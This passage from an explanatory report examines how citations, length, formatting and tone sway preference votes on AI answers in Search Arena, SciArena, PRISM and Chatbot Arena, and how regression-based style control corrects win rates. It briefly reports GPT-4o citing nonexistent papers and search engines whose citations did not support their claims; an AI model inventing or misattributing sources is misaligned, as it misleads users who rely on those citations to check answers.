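Miroyan and colleagues opened Search Arena in March 2025 as a tab on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI models. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can vote for one, call a tie or rate both as bad. Over seven weeks the researchers collected 12,652 votes, mostly on models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI that search the web before answering. The dataset has 11,650 users, an average of about one vote each, so repeated ratings from the same people should matter much less than in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

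Voters could click on the citations in the text and expand a list of references. Each company formats its citations differently, which might reveal which model wrote an answer, so the researchers randomly showed answers either in the company's own format or in a standard one. The format did not significantly affect the votes.

To check that people were not voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreement is expected, since only the person who asked a question knows exactly what they wanted.

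The researchers then added the difference in citation count to a Bradley–Terry model and estimated a coefficient of 0.209. The coefficient for length was 0.334. They normalised the differences, so each coefficient measures the effect of one normalised unit rather than one more citation or word. If that unit is one standard deviation, as is common, an answer that exceeds an equally strong rival by one standard deviation in citations would win about 55% of the time, and one that exceeds it by one standard deviation in length would win about 58%.

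The regression includes each model's strength, so the result doesn't simply mean that strong models cite more. But the same model can answer one question better than another, and it may cite more sources when its search has gone well.

Length is a more serious problem, because a longer answer has room for more citations. The paper's appendices describe length and citation count as separate controls. Miroyan and colleagues did combine length, citation count and types of source in one regression, but they report only the AI models' adjusted scores from it. If they estimated the coefficients for citation count (0.209) and length (0.334) separately, some or all of the citation effect could be due to length. By a rough calculation, holding length equal would reduce the citation coefficient to about 0.12 if the correlation between the differences in length and in citations were 0.3, to 0.06 if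 it were 0.5, and to zero if it were 0.63. The paper doesn't report this correlation.

Comparisons between versions of the same model also don't show whether citations themselves win votes. Perplexity's sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to use more search results and 57.6% at the standard setting. At the higher setting it cited more sources, but it also wrote longer answers and had more material to work from. The same change made no significant difference for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Perplexity's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning and still did at least as well, so voters were not simply choosing the answer with more citations.

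The association also varied by type of request, from strongest for analysis, such as weighing the pros and cons of nuclear energy, to not significant for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. This fits the earlier prediction that cues matter least when raters can easily test an answer, although sources may also simply be more useful in an analysis.

With the number of citations held equal, voters favoured answers that cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow (coefficient 0.073), blogs and community sites (0.061) and social media (0.057), but disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues looked at rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that its articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. In one comparison about sports news, the winning answer cited a news outlet's sports pages, which had more recent information. Voters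 may therefore have reacted to the content taken from a source as much as to the source's reputation.

### Citations that did not support the claim

Miroyan and colleagues also tested whether it mattered if a citation supported its claim. They sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the cited pages, dropping samples whose pages they could not retrieve. This left more than 20,000 pages from 780 conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the web address cited for it. It used the text of each page to label the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with them.

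Miroyan and colleagues counted the supporting, irrelevant and contradicting pairs in each answer and put the three counts into the Bradley–Terry model. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, while contradicting ones had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. In their poster at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, they claim more broadly that users "are not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources".

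Because the researchers normalised the counts, equal coefficients don't mean that one irrelevant citation was worth as much as one supporting citation. If two answers typically differed by six supporting citations but only three irrelevant ones, equal coefficients would give each irrelevant citation twice the weight of a supporting one. That would be a strange preference, and would suggest that the count was a proxy for something else. The sample is also small. Even if all 780 conversations ended in a vote for one answer or the other, the margin of error on each coefficient would be roughly 0.14, so supporting citations could be worth noticeably more than irrelevant ones.

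Length could again explain part of the result. An answer that makes more claims tends to have more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones, and the researchers do not report controlling for length in this regression. Voters who liked thorough answers and never looked at a citation could produce positive coefficients of similar size for both kinds of citation.

Gemini also labeled some near misses "irrelevant". The researchers had told it to use that label for claims "completely irrelevant" to the page, but the examples they looked at included sources on related subjects, invented connections, and claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. These faults are harder to notice than the random web addresses in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

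The result for citations that contradict their claims is even harder to interpret. If there were few such citations, the estimate would be too imprecise to show whether they made voters less likely to choose an answer.

King, Miroyan and Wu write in a post on the site's blog, *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference*, that simply having more citations makes a model more likely to win, even if users don't click the links. This goes beyond the evidence, because the paper calls its analysis "purely correlational" and neither the paper nor the post reports how often voters clicked. The post also says that people vote for the answers they find most "helpful, trustworthy, or insightful". A voter who gives some credit for visible sources may think she is judging trustworthiness, as the site intends.

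### Cited answers against uncited ones

Even answers to simple factual questions in Search Arena had 5.7 citations on average, so the coefficient of 0.209 mostly reflects choices between answers with more citations and answers with fewer. Raters face a different choice when they compare a cited answer with a forum post that has no sources. Miroyan and colleagues came closest to testing that choice when they entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in Search Arena without web access, against models that could search.

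The models with search won 126 of the 315 comparisons, lost 90 and tied 99. If each tie counts as half a win, their win rate was 56%. The researchers also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on the ordinary Chatbot Arena, where they switched off the citations to avoid biasing the vote. The version with search won 143 of 544 comparisons, lost 156 and tied 245, for a win rate of 49%.

Visible citations could have won the votes behind the seven-point gap, but other differences could also explain it. Search Arena users asked more questions that needed current information, which a model without web access often lacks, and the opponents were different. On factual questions in the ordinary arena, voters significantly preferred the version with search even though they could not see its sources, so searching improved some answers regardless of whether citations were displayed.

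### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed votes from people with more expertise. The larger dataset, SciArena, contains 102 researchers' preferences between AI answers to scientific questions, and the paper used 12,249 comparisons of answers from 23 models. The smaller, ResearchQA, provided 169 comparisons by 31 annotators with doctoral-level training. Both groups had access to the cited sources.

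The analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity, which Hou and colleagues measure with a formula from information theory:

$$\text{diversity} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *n* is the number of different sources and *pᵢ* is the share of the answer's citations that go to source *i*. Four invented answers show how the two measures differ:

| Answer | Citations | Diversity |
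|---|---|---|
| Four sources, each cited once | 4 | 2.0 |
| Four sources, each cited twice | 8 | 2.0 |
| One source cited five times, three cited once | 8 | 1.5 |
| Eight sources, each cited once | 8 | 3.0 |

Hou and colleagues put both measures into a regression, along with the answer's length and how much of its content the other answer lacked. For SciArena, they also adjusted for which models had written the answers. The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when its lead over the other answer on a feature grows by one standard deviation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

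| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.05) |
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 (+0.1 to +3.5) | +11.7 (+5.3 to +18.0) |
| Mismatched citations | Not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Age of sources | +0.7 (−0.3 to +1.7) | Not measured |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to +1.0) | +21.4 (+13.9 to +29.0) |
| Unique content | +4.2 (+1.0 to +7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to +8.2) |

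In both datasets, people preferred answers with more diverse sources but fewer citations. The SciArena result for the number of citations is fairly secure, but its result for diversity and the ResearchQA result for the number of citations only just reach statistical significance.

The ResearchQA regression also doesn't control for which model wrote each answer, a problem that the confidence intervals don't reflect. Every comparison was between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them usually wrote better answers, and also wrote longer ones with more varied sources, some of that model's general advantage would appear in the regression as an effect of length and source diversity. The 21-point effect of length, which has no counterpart in SciArena, may come partly from this.

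Mismatched citations are numbers in the text without an entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cites. Annotators can see this fault without opening a source, for example when an answer cites "[7]" but lists only six references. The penalty therefore suggests that careful readers notice visible faults in citations, but it doesn't show that they check whether a source supports a claim. Search Arena's voters apparently missed citations that didn't support the claims. The same regression on automated judges' votes showed no such penalty.

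### Why the public and the researchers seem to disagree

In comparable units, a one-standard-deviation increase in citations is associated with a gain of about five percentage points in Search Arena and a loss of 3.5 in SciArena. The two estimates measure somewhat different things. Hou and colleagues controlled for diversity, so their figure describes extra citations that leave diversity unchanged, as when an answer cites the same four sources twice instead of once. A researcher could dislike that repetition and still welcome a fifth source. Miroyan and colleagues did not control for diversity, so their coefficient combines the effect of citing more often with the effect of citing more sources.

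The diversity measure also grows more slowly with each added source. When all sources are cited equally often, a fifth raises it from 2.0 to 2.3, and a ninth from 3.0 to 3.2. If researchers liked the first few sources and found later ones excessive, the regression could show a positive effect of diversity and a negative effect of the number of sources, even if nobody cared about repetition. Hou and colleagues note that their analysis assumes linear effects and that real preferences may be more complicated.

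Length may also explain some of the disagreement. Hou and colleagues held length equal, but it is not clear whether Miroyan and colleagues did when they estimated the citation coefficient. If they did not, their coefficient could include some of the public's preference for longer answers.

SciArena and Search Arena also differed in how the systems got their sources. In each SciArena comparison, both models wrote from the same set of retrieved papers, so the one that cited more had not found more. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search, so a longer list of sources could be a sign of better research. Voters there could have preferred answers with more citations only because those answers contained more useful information.

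The voters also differed. Researchers are better placed than the public to notice that a citation is padding, and the theories of persuasion described earlier predict that experts rely less on such cues. Access to sources is a less convincing explanation, because Search Arena's voters could open them too. Researchers may have opened them more often, but neither paper reports how often voters did. SciArena's citations are also longer. They give authors and years, as in "(Wei et al. 2023a, Lin et al. 2021a)", so four in a row interrupt a sentence much more than "[1][2][3][4]" does.

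These explanations are compatible, and the published results can't show how much each contributes. Miroyan and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could rerun their regression with length and diversity included. If the coefficient for the number of citations turned negative, most of the disagreement would have come from the analysis. If it stayed at about 0.2, differences between the voters or the systems would be a more likely explanation.

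Hou and colleagues also left out every comparison in which either answer had no citations, so their finding that people prefer fewer citations doesn't mean people prefer none. People might prefer an answer with three citations to both one with twelve and one with none, and the regression would show only the first preference. The study also left out ties, so its percentages apply to cases in which raters clearly preferred one answer.

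### Usefulness and citation accuracy in early search engines

In an earlier study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) compared how useful answers seemed with how accurate their citations were. They put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023 and paid 34 trained crowdworkers to judge the answers. Workers first rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an answer was fluent and that it was "helpful and informative", then opened the cited pages and judged whether they supported the text. The workers therefore rated usefulness without having to check the sources first, like a rater who never opens them.

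| Search engine | Usefulness rating | Statements fully supported by their citations | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements, and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to. The 51.5% figure reflects a strict standard, since Liu and colleagues expected a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic". Nakano and colleagues' raters could accept common knowledge without a source.

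The engines with more accurate citations received lower usefulness ratings, with a correlation of −0.96. But this correlation is based on only four engines, and their ratings differ by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale. A correlation between individual answers would be much more informative, because the four engines can differ in many ways besides citation accuracy.

Liu and colleagues suspect that engines with accurate citations were copying from their sources. A copied sentence nearly always matches the page it came from, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use. Among the four engines, Bing Chat also produced the text closest to its sources.

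YouChat's results are evidence against a simple preference for citations. Raters found its answers the most useful, although its citations supported only about one statement in nine and many of its statements had no citation. Fluent writing that addressed the question evidently mattered more to these raters than visible support for each claim. The engines date from early 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems.

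### What people say they value and what they reward

Raters may want accurate answers and still give high ratings for other qualities. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied this gap in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated from 0 to 100 how much they cared about various qualities in AI responses. Of the seven qualities Chen and colleagues analysed, helpfulness (89.6) and factuality (88.7) scored highest. Participants then asked their own questions and scored up to four models' responses to each, for a total of 29,347 ratings.

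Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of the text. They designed seven to represent qualities in the survey. The other five, including length and formatting, were not in the survey. They then compared responses to the same question, adjusting for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how much a response's score out of 100 changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

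| Feature | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the question | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.9 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.6 |
| Caution phrases | Yes, as safety | +0.1 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.1 |

Together, the five features missing from the survey predicted ratings at least as well as the seven that represented people's stated priorities. Length had the largest effect, but this shrank to 1.8 points when people compared two responses from the same model later in a conversation.

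In Chen and colleagues' study, cautious wording made almost no difference to scores, while refusals lowered them. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers rated cautious texts poorly, but those texts contained many more refusals than the others, so refusals may explain part of the low ratings. However, Chen and colleagues chose their caution phrases to represent safety, so their result may not apply to expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure".

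Participants who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on it, but they did not, on average, give significantly more weight to the text feature designed to represent it. People therefore seem to reward their perception of the qualities they say they value. Longer responses were among those that participants perceived as more factual and informative, so someone who wants facts may end up favoring longer answers.

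Citations might work the same way, but Chen and colleagues did not measure them, and half the responses were 57 words or shorter. In Li and Aral's experiment, which offers more direct evidence, adding references slightly raised a trust score that included perceived accuracy.

Participants in PRISM also explained their choices by rating how much each quality had mattered. These ratings had a standardised association of 0.55 with how well participants thought the response had done on that quality, but only 0.03 with the response's actual extra length. As with the Stack Overflow programmers, the explanations don't show what in the response led people to judge it that way.

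More specific comments were more informative about how people rated answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Asking raters how many sources they want may therefore show more about whether citations matter to them than asking whether they value accuracy.

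## Correcting win rates for style by regression

An evaluator who can estimate from votes how strongly raters reward a style feature can also estimate how a system would have done if its answers had matched the reference answers on that feature. Style control does this by adding style differences to the Bradley–Terry model and then comparing systems with those differences set to zero.

Take an invented system that wins 65% of its comparisons, which is 0.62 in log-odds. On some style feature, its answers exceed the reference answers by 1.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning. Style then accounts for 0.30, and removing it leaves a win rate of 58%:

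$$0.62 - (1.5 \times 0.2) = 0.32, \qquad \text{sigmoid}(0.32) = 58\%$$

Uncertainty in the coefficient makes the corrected win rate uncertain too. If the 0.2 has a standard error of 0.05, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 61%, and random error in the 65% would widen that range.

A given shift in log-odds changes a win probability less when it is close to 0% or 100%, so a careful evaluator corrects each question's win probability before averaging. If the system wins 95% of comparisons on half the questions and 35% on the other half, for the same overall rate of 65%, subtracting 0.30 from the log-odds in each half lowers the average only to 61%.

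### How Chatbot Arena estimated the effects

In August 2024, Li and colleagues used style control to investigate two puzzles in Chatbot Arena's rankings. The small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, and Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. The researchers measured the length of each answer in tokens and counted its headings, lists and bold phrases, which chatbots produce with a notation called Markdown. For each feature *f*, they calculated a relative difference between answers A and B:

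$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A 20-token gap gives a ratio of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Normalising the features puts them all on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared.

The model then has a strength *s* for each AI model and a coefficient *b* for each style feature:

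$$\text{log-odds that A wins} = s_A - s_B + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + b_3 z_3 + b_4 z_4$$

The regression estimates the strengths and the coefficients together by finding the values that best predict the votes. It can separate the effect of length from strength because each model's answers vary in length from question to question. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, a fixed difference in strength can't explain the pattern, so the regression attributes it to length.

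The researchers fitted the model with different sets of features. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the version of their post on the site of the group that then ran the arena, gives these coefficients:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

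Length matters far more than formatting. If the length coefficient is per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's wins about 56% of the time. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient then includes part of the effect of length. Length may have inflated Search Arena's citation coefficient in the same way.

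The rankings changed considerably, as these examples from LMSYS show. Some models share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Presentation therefore partly explained both puzzles. The post's summary also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but the model stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts.

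### Adding tone, loading time and position

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena, the company that grew out of the LMSYS project, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. The study used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and added these to the regression. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, a neutral one −0.026 and a negative one −0.043, while emojis made almost no difference. Length still had by far the largest effect, at 0.238. After this correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7, whose tone was more subdued, rose.

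Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this raw win rate also reflects which models wrote the very positive answers and how long those answers were. Arena (formerly LMArena) takes it as evidence that people prefer emotional expression to dry, factual writing. When Arena dropped length and formatting from the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, so length and formatting explain some of the tone's apparent appeal.

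These categories measure warmth, not assertiveness. Gemini's instructions defined neutral as calm, factual and straightforward, which could describe both an unqualified claim and a hedged one. Sentiment control therefore doesn't correct for the confident tone that Hosking and colleagues studied.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies style control to votes that users cast during ordinary conversations in a chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI added differences in length, formatting and loading time to its regression, and a term for whether a model was already in use in the conversation. With the style controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

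Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have associated the wait with deeper thought, but acknowledges that something the regression leaves out could explain the preference.

Arena still uses this approach. Arena's *FAQ* gives style control as an example of how easy it is to add features to the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduces open-source code that anyone can use to fit such a model to the company's public data.

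Arena has since corrected for influences other than style. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of users' chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. In May 2026, Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. Removing the effect of position is easy to justify because position doesn't change how useful an answer is. It is harder to justify removing the effects of length and citations, which can help the reader.

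### Correcting a win rate against a fixed opponent

Chatbot Arena compares many models with one another. AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, is closer to an evaluation with reference answers because it compares every system's answers with those of the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. For each of 805 instructions, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the system's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

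AlpacaEval's designers at first left length uncontrolled because people showed a similar preference for long answers. Developers then found that they could raise their scores considerably by making their systems wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For system *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, their model is

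$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\text{sd}(L_m - L_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The difference between the θ terms is the system's general advantage over the baseline. In the next term, *L* is an answer's length, sd is the standard deviation of the length difference, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer longer has little effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, which may affect the two models differently.

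After fitting the model to the judge's preferences, the researchers set the length difference to zero and average the resulting probabilities:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{sigmoid}(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x)\big]$$

The corrected score still has the properties of a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against a second, the second scores 40% against the first.

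To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Across the models they tested, the relative variation caused by these instructions fell from about 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

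The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). The better match suggests that the automated judge had rewarded length more than people do. It can't show that the corrected win rate is free of bias, because Chatbot Arena's voters also liked long answers and its ranking did not yet control for style.

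### Letting the effect vary

Arena's regression gives each style feature one coefficient for all kinds of question. A mixed-effects model estimates an average coefficient, called a fixed effect, and lets each group of questions differ from it. For example, citations might matter more in medicine than in engineering. These differences are called random effects, and the model assumes that the groups' coefficients follow a bell curve around the average. It moves the estimates for small groups towards the average, so a few unusual votes don't produce an extreme result.

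This was useful for the scientific answers that Hou and colleagues analysed. Their 12,249 SciArena comparisons covered 480 pairs of AI models, or about 26 per pair, too few to estimate each pair's coefficients separately. They began with a regression that included random effects for AI models, pairs of models, subjects and types of question, then removed those that did not improve the fit enough. The final regression of human votes let the effect of citation count vary between subjects. It also produced a ranking of the AI models that correlated at 0.92 with SciArena's own.

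A mixed-effects model can also include a term for each rater to account for repeated votes from the same person, but Hou and colleagues did not include one. Neither kind of term can make up for a lack of variation in the data, which is the main difficulty with reference answers.

### When every system answer has citations

Suppose a system cites sources in every answer and the reference answers never do. Let *q* be its average advantage in quality, in log-odds, and *b* the effect of having citations when the other answer has none. For question *i*, the model is

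$$\text{log-odds that the system wins} = q + b\,c_i$$

where *cᵢ* is 1 if only the system's answer has citations. Here *cᵢ* is 1 for every question, so the log-odds are always *q* + *b*. Adding any amount to *q* and subtracting it from *b* leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The votes therefore determine the sum, but contain no information about how to divide it. If the system wins 65% of comparisons, all these explanations fit equally well:

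| Quality difference *q* | Citation effect *b* | Sum | Win rate without the citation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 58% |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% |
| −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 45% |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. More votes would not solve it. More systems would not solve it either if each one always cites or never cites, because every new system adds its own unknown *q*.

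Software may still return an estimate, because many programs add a penalty for large coefficients (regularisation) to stop a model from fitting noise. With equal penalties on *q* and *b*, the program would assign 0.31 to each. With a penalty only on *b*, it would attribute the whole 0.62 to quality and make no correction. Either result would come from the penalty, since every row of the table fits the votes equally well.

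Dubois and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when they tried to cheat their own benchmark. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the short answers were now bad, so the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted that GPT-4 would do well at equal length. GPT-4's win rate with these answers was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Adding a weak penalty on the length coefficient, which makes the regression attribute poor performance to the model first, reduced the 25.9% to 12.2%. The penalty helped because the researchers knew that the answers were bad, but an evaluator who sees cited answers winning doesn't know in advance whether quality or citations caused the wins.

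Counting citations, instead of recording only whether an answer has any, does not solve the problem. Under Arena's formula, the relative difference between an answer with *n* citations and one with none is (*n* − 0)/(*n* + 0), which is 1 whether *n* is 2 or 20. The raw count does vary, so a regression could estimate the effect of each extra citation and extrapolate to zero citations. But the first citation may matter much more than later ones. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, going from no citations to one raised trust by 0.37 points, while going from one to five raised it by 0.07, or less than 0.02 per citation. A line fitted only to the answers with citations would have missed nearly all of the first citation's effect.

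A few uncited answers would allow only a poor estimate of *b*. If 100 of a system's 1,000 answers had no citations, the margin of error would be about ±0.4, as large as the style shifts used earlier to illustrate bias. The system may also have left out citations because it found no good sources, and those answers would then probably be worse for other reasons. Randomly choosing which answers get citations would remove this second problem.

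### Borrowing a coefficient

An evaluator could instead take the citation effect from another dataset. This assumes that the new raters respond to citations as the old ones did, and that the questions and instructions are similar. It also assumes that both datasets measure the same contrast. Search Arena and SciArena mostly measure the effect of having more or fewer citations, but an evaluator whose reference answers have no citations needs the effect of having any at all.

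Even the direction of the correction depends on which dataset the evaluator chooses. Suppose that the system with a 65% win rate has 1.5 standard deviations more citations than the reference answers. Correcting with Search Arena's coefficient of about 0.21 would lower the win rate to 58%, if the coefficient is per standard deviation. Correcting with the 3.5-point drop that Hou and colleagues found in SciArena, or roughly −0.14 in log-odds, would raise it to about 70%, because this correction assumes that the citations hurt the system's win rate.

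It may be more useful to calculate how large the citation effect would have to be to erase the system's lead. For a system that wins 65% of its comparisons, the effect would have to be 0.62, meaning that a cited answer would beat an equally good uncited one 65% of the time. The largest effect implied by the experiments on single answers was 0.36, or a 59% win rate, which would still leave the system ahead at 56%. A system that won only 55% of its comparisons would lose its lead to an effect of just 0.20. Since citations may sway real voters more than those ratings suggest, the first system's lead is fairly safe but not certain, and the second's is very doubtful.

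### Quality that the regression does not measure

Even when a style feature varies, its coefficient may include the effect of answer quality that the regression leaves out. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes its answer longer and more likely to be correct. If voters choose the answer because it is correct, the regression attributes some of that preference to length, and style control then penalises every model that writes long answers. If models instead ramble when they don't know the answer, the regression will underestimate how much voters like length.

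Tone has the same problem, as two of LMArena's examples show. Its example of a negative answer criticises the wording of a riddle about a girl's sisters and then gets the riddle wrong. Its example of a very negative answer correctly tells a user that nobody ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Voters could reject the first for its mistake or choose the second for its accuracy, and the regression would count both choices as effects of tone.

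Evaluators can reduce this problem by measuring more of the content. Hou and colleagues included how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival, and an evaluator with expert judgements of accuracy could add those too. This helps only with the kinds of quality that someone has measured. Evaluators can also deliberately change the style and check whether the corrected score stays the same, as Dubois and colleagues did with length, though asking a model for more detail also changes the content. Li and colleagues called their analysis observational and said they planned randomised trials of length and formatting.

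### Removing value along with bias

Even a perfectly estimated coefficient can lead to the wrong correction, because setting the style difference to zero removes both the bias and the part of a feature's effect that reflects better answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* argues that length affects win rates through the amount of information in an answer. If so, correcting for length penalises a system for giving readers more information, even when they want it.

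Loading time in SEAL Showdown is a clearer example. Scale AI tested versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but were slower. Before style control, the two versions of Claude Opus 4 shared sixth place. Afterwards, the version without thinking was third and the other was eighth. If users preferred the slower answers because the extra reasoning had improved them, the correction removed a real quality advantage from the thinking version's score.

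Supporters of style control can reply that it is meant for a narrower question. Dubois and colleagues ask how a system would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, and they describe equal length as a simplifying assumption. An evaluator who wants to compare only the text of the answers can reasonably ask the same question about citations. The question makes less sense for someone choosing a system to use, because the citations come with the system.

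An evaluator who thinks citations have some value could remove only part of their effect. In the example at the start, removing all 0.30 lowers the win rate from 65% to 58%, while removing half lowers it to 62%. The votes don't record why a rater chose the cited answer, so an evaluator can't tell from them whether half is the right share.

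## Designing comparisons that separate style from content

When a system always cites sources and the reference answers never do, regression can't separate the effect of citations on ratings from the effect of answer quality. The evaluator has to change the comparison, either by editing the answers before raters see them or by changing the raters and how they work.

### Equalising the citations

The simplest edit is to delete the citations, as Nakano and colleagues did before comparing WebGPT with Reddit. Raters then can't reward an answer for its bracketed numbers, and they have one fewer clue about who wrote it. But they also lose the easiest way to check the answer, which helps systems that invent sources, as GPT-4o did when it cited many nonexistent papers without a search tool. Deletion also leaves phrases such as "a 2019 trial found" in the text, and cutting those would change what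 the answer claims.

Another option is to have people write reference answers with citations in the system's format, as WebGPT's contractors and OpenScholar's experts did. Raters can then check both answers, and neither stands out for having sources. The main drawback is the labour of researching and writing the reference answers. The win rate also then measures how the system compares with paid researchers, rather than with the forum posts that people would otherwise read. A shared format also doesn't equalise the number and variety of sources, both of which Hou and colleagues found to be associated with researchers' votes.

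### Rewriting both answers in one style

A language model could rewrite the system's answer and the reference answer in the same tone, length and layout. This would remove many more clues, including the mannerisms that let raters recognise a chatbot. But it is difficult to change the style without changing anything else.

In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to answer in one of 12 styles, such as "concise" or "friendly". An automated judge compared these answers with ones the models had written without a style instruction. It rated the concise answers more expert than the ordinary ones only 26% of the time, and more helpful 23% of the time. When the researchers told Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, the judge rated its answers more expert than ordinary ones 71% of the time but more concise only 48% of the time.

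These models were writing new answers, so they could leave out facts as well as change their tone. Rewriting a finished answer can also change its content, though the side effects might be smaller. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o-mini to make a system's answers as concise as possible, keeping every factual claim but cutting helpful tips and comments. The system's score from an automated judge fell by 63%, but the shorter answers had probably lost useful content as well as padding.

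When a model rewrites an answer, it also introduces features of its own style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by rewriting twice. To test the effect of jargon, for example, the researchers have a model add jargon to an answer, then rewrite the result without it. They compare only the two rewritten versions, not the original. Because the model wrote both, its incidental changes should largely cancel out.

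Rewriting answers is a good way to measure the effect of one style feature, but a poor way to measure a system's win rate, because raters never see what the system or the human originally wrote. Someone also has to check that the rewriting didn't change the claims. For tone, it may be safer to change individual words, as Park and colleagues did, than to have a model rewrite whole answers.

### Helping raters judge the content

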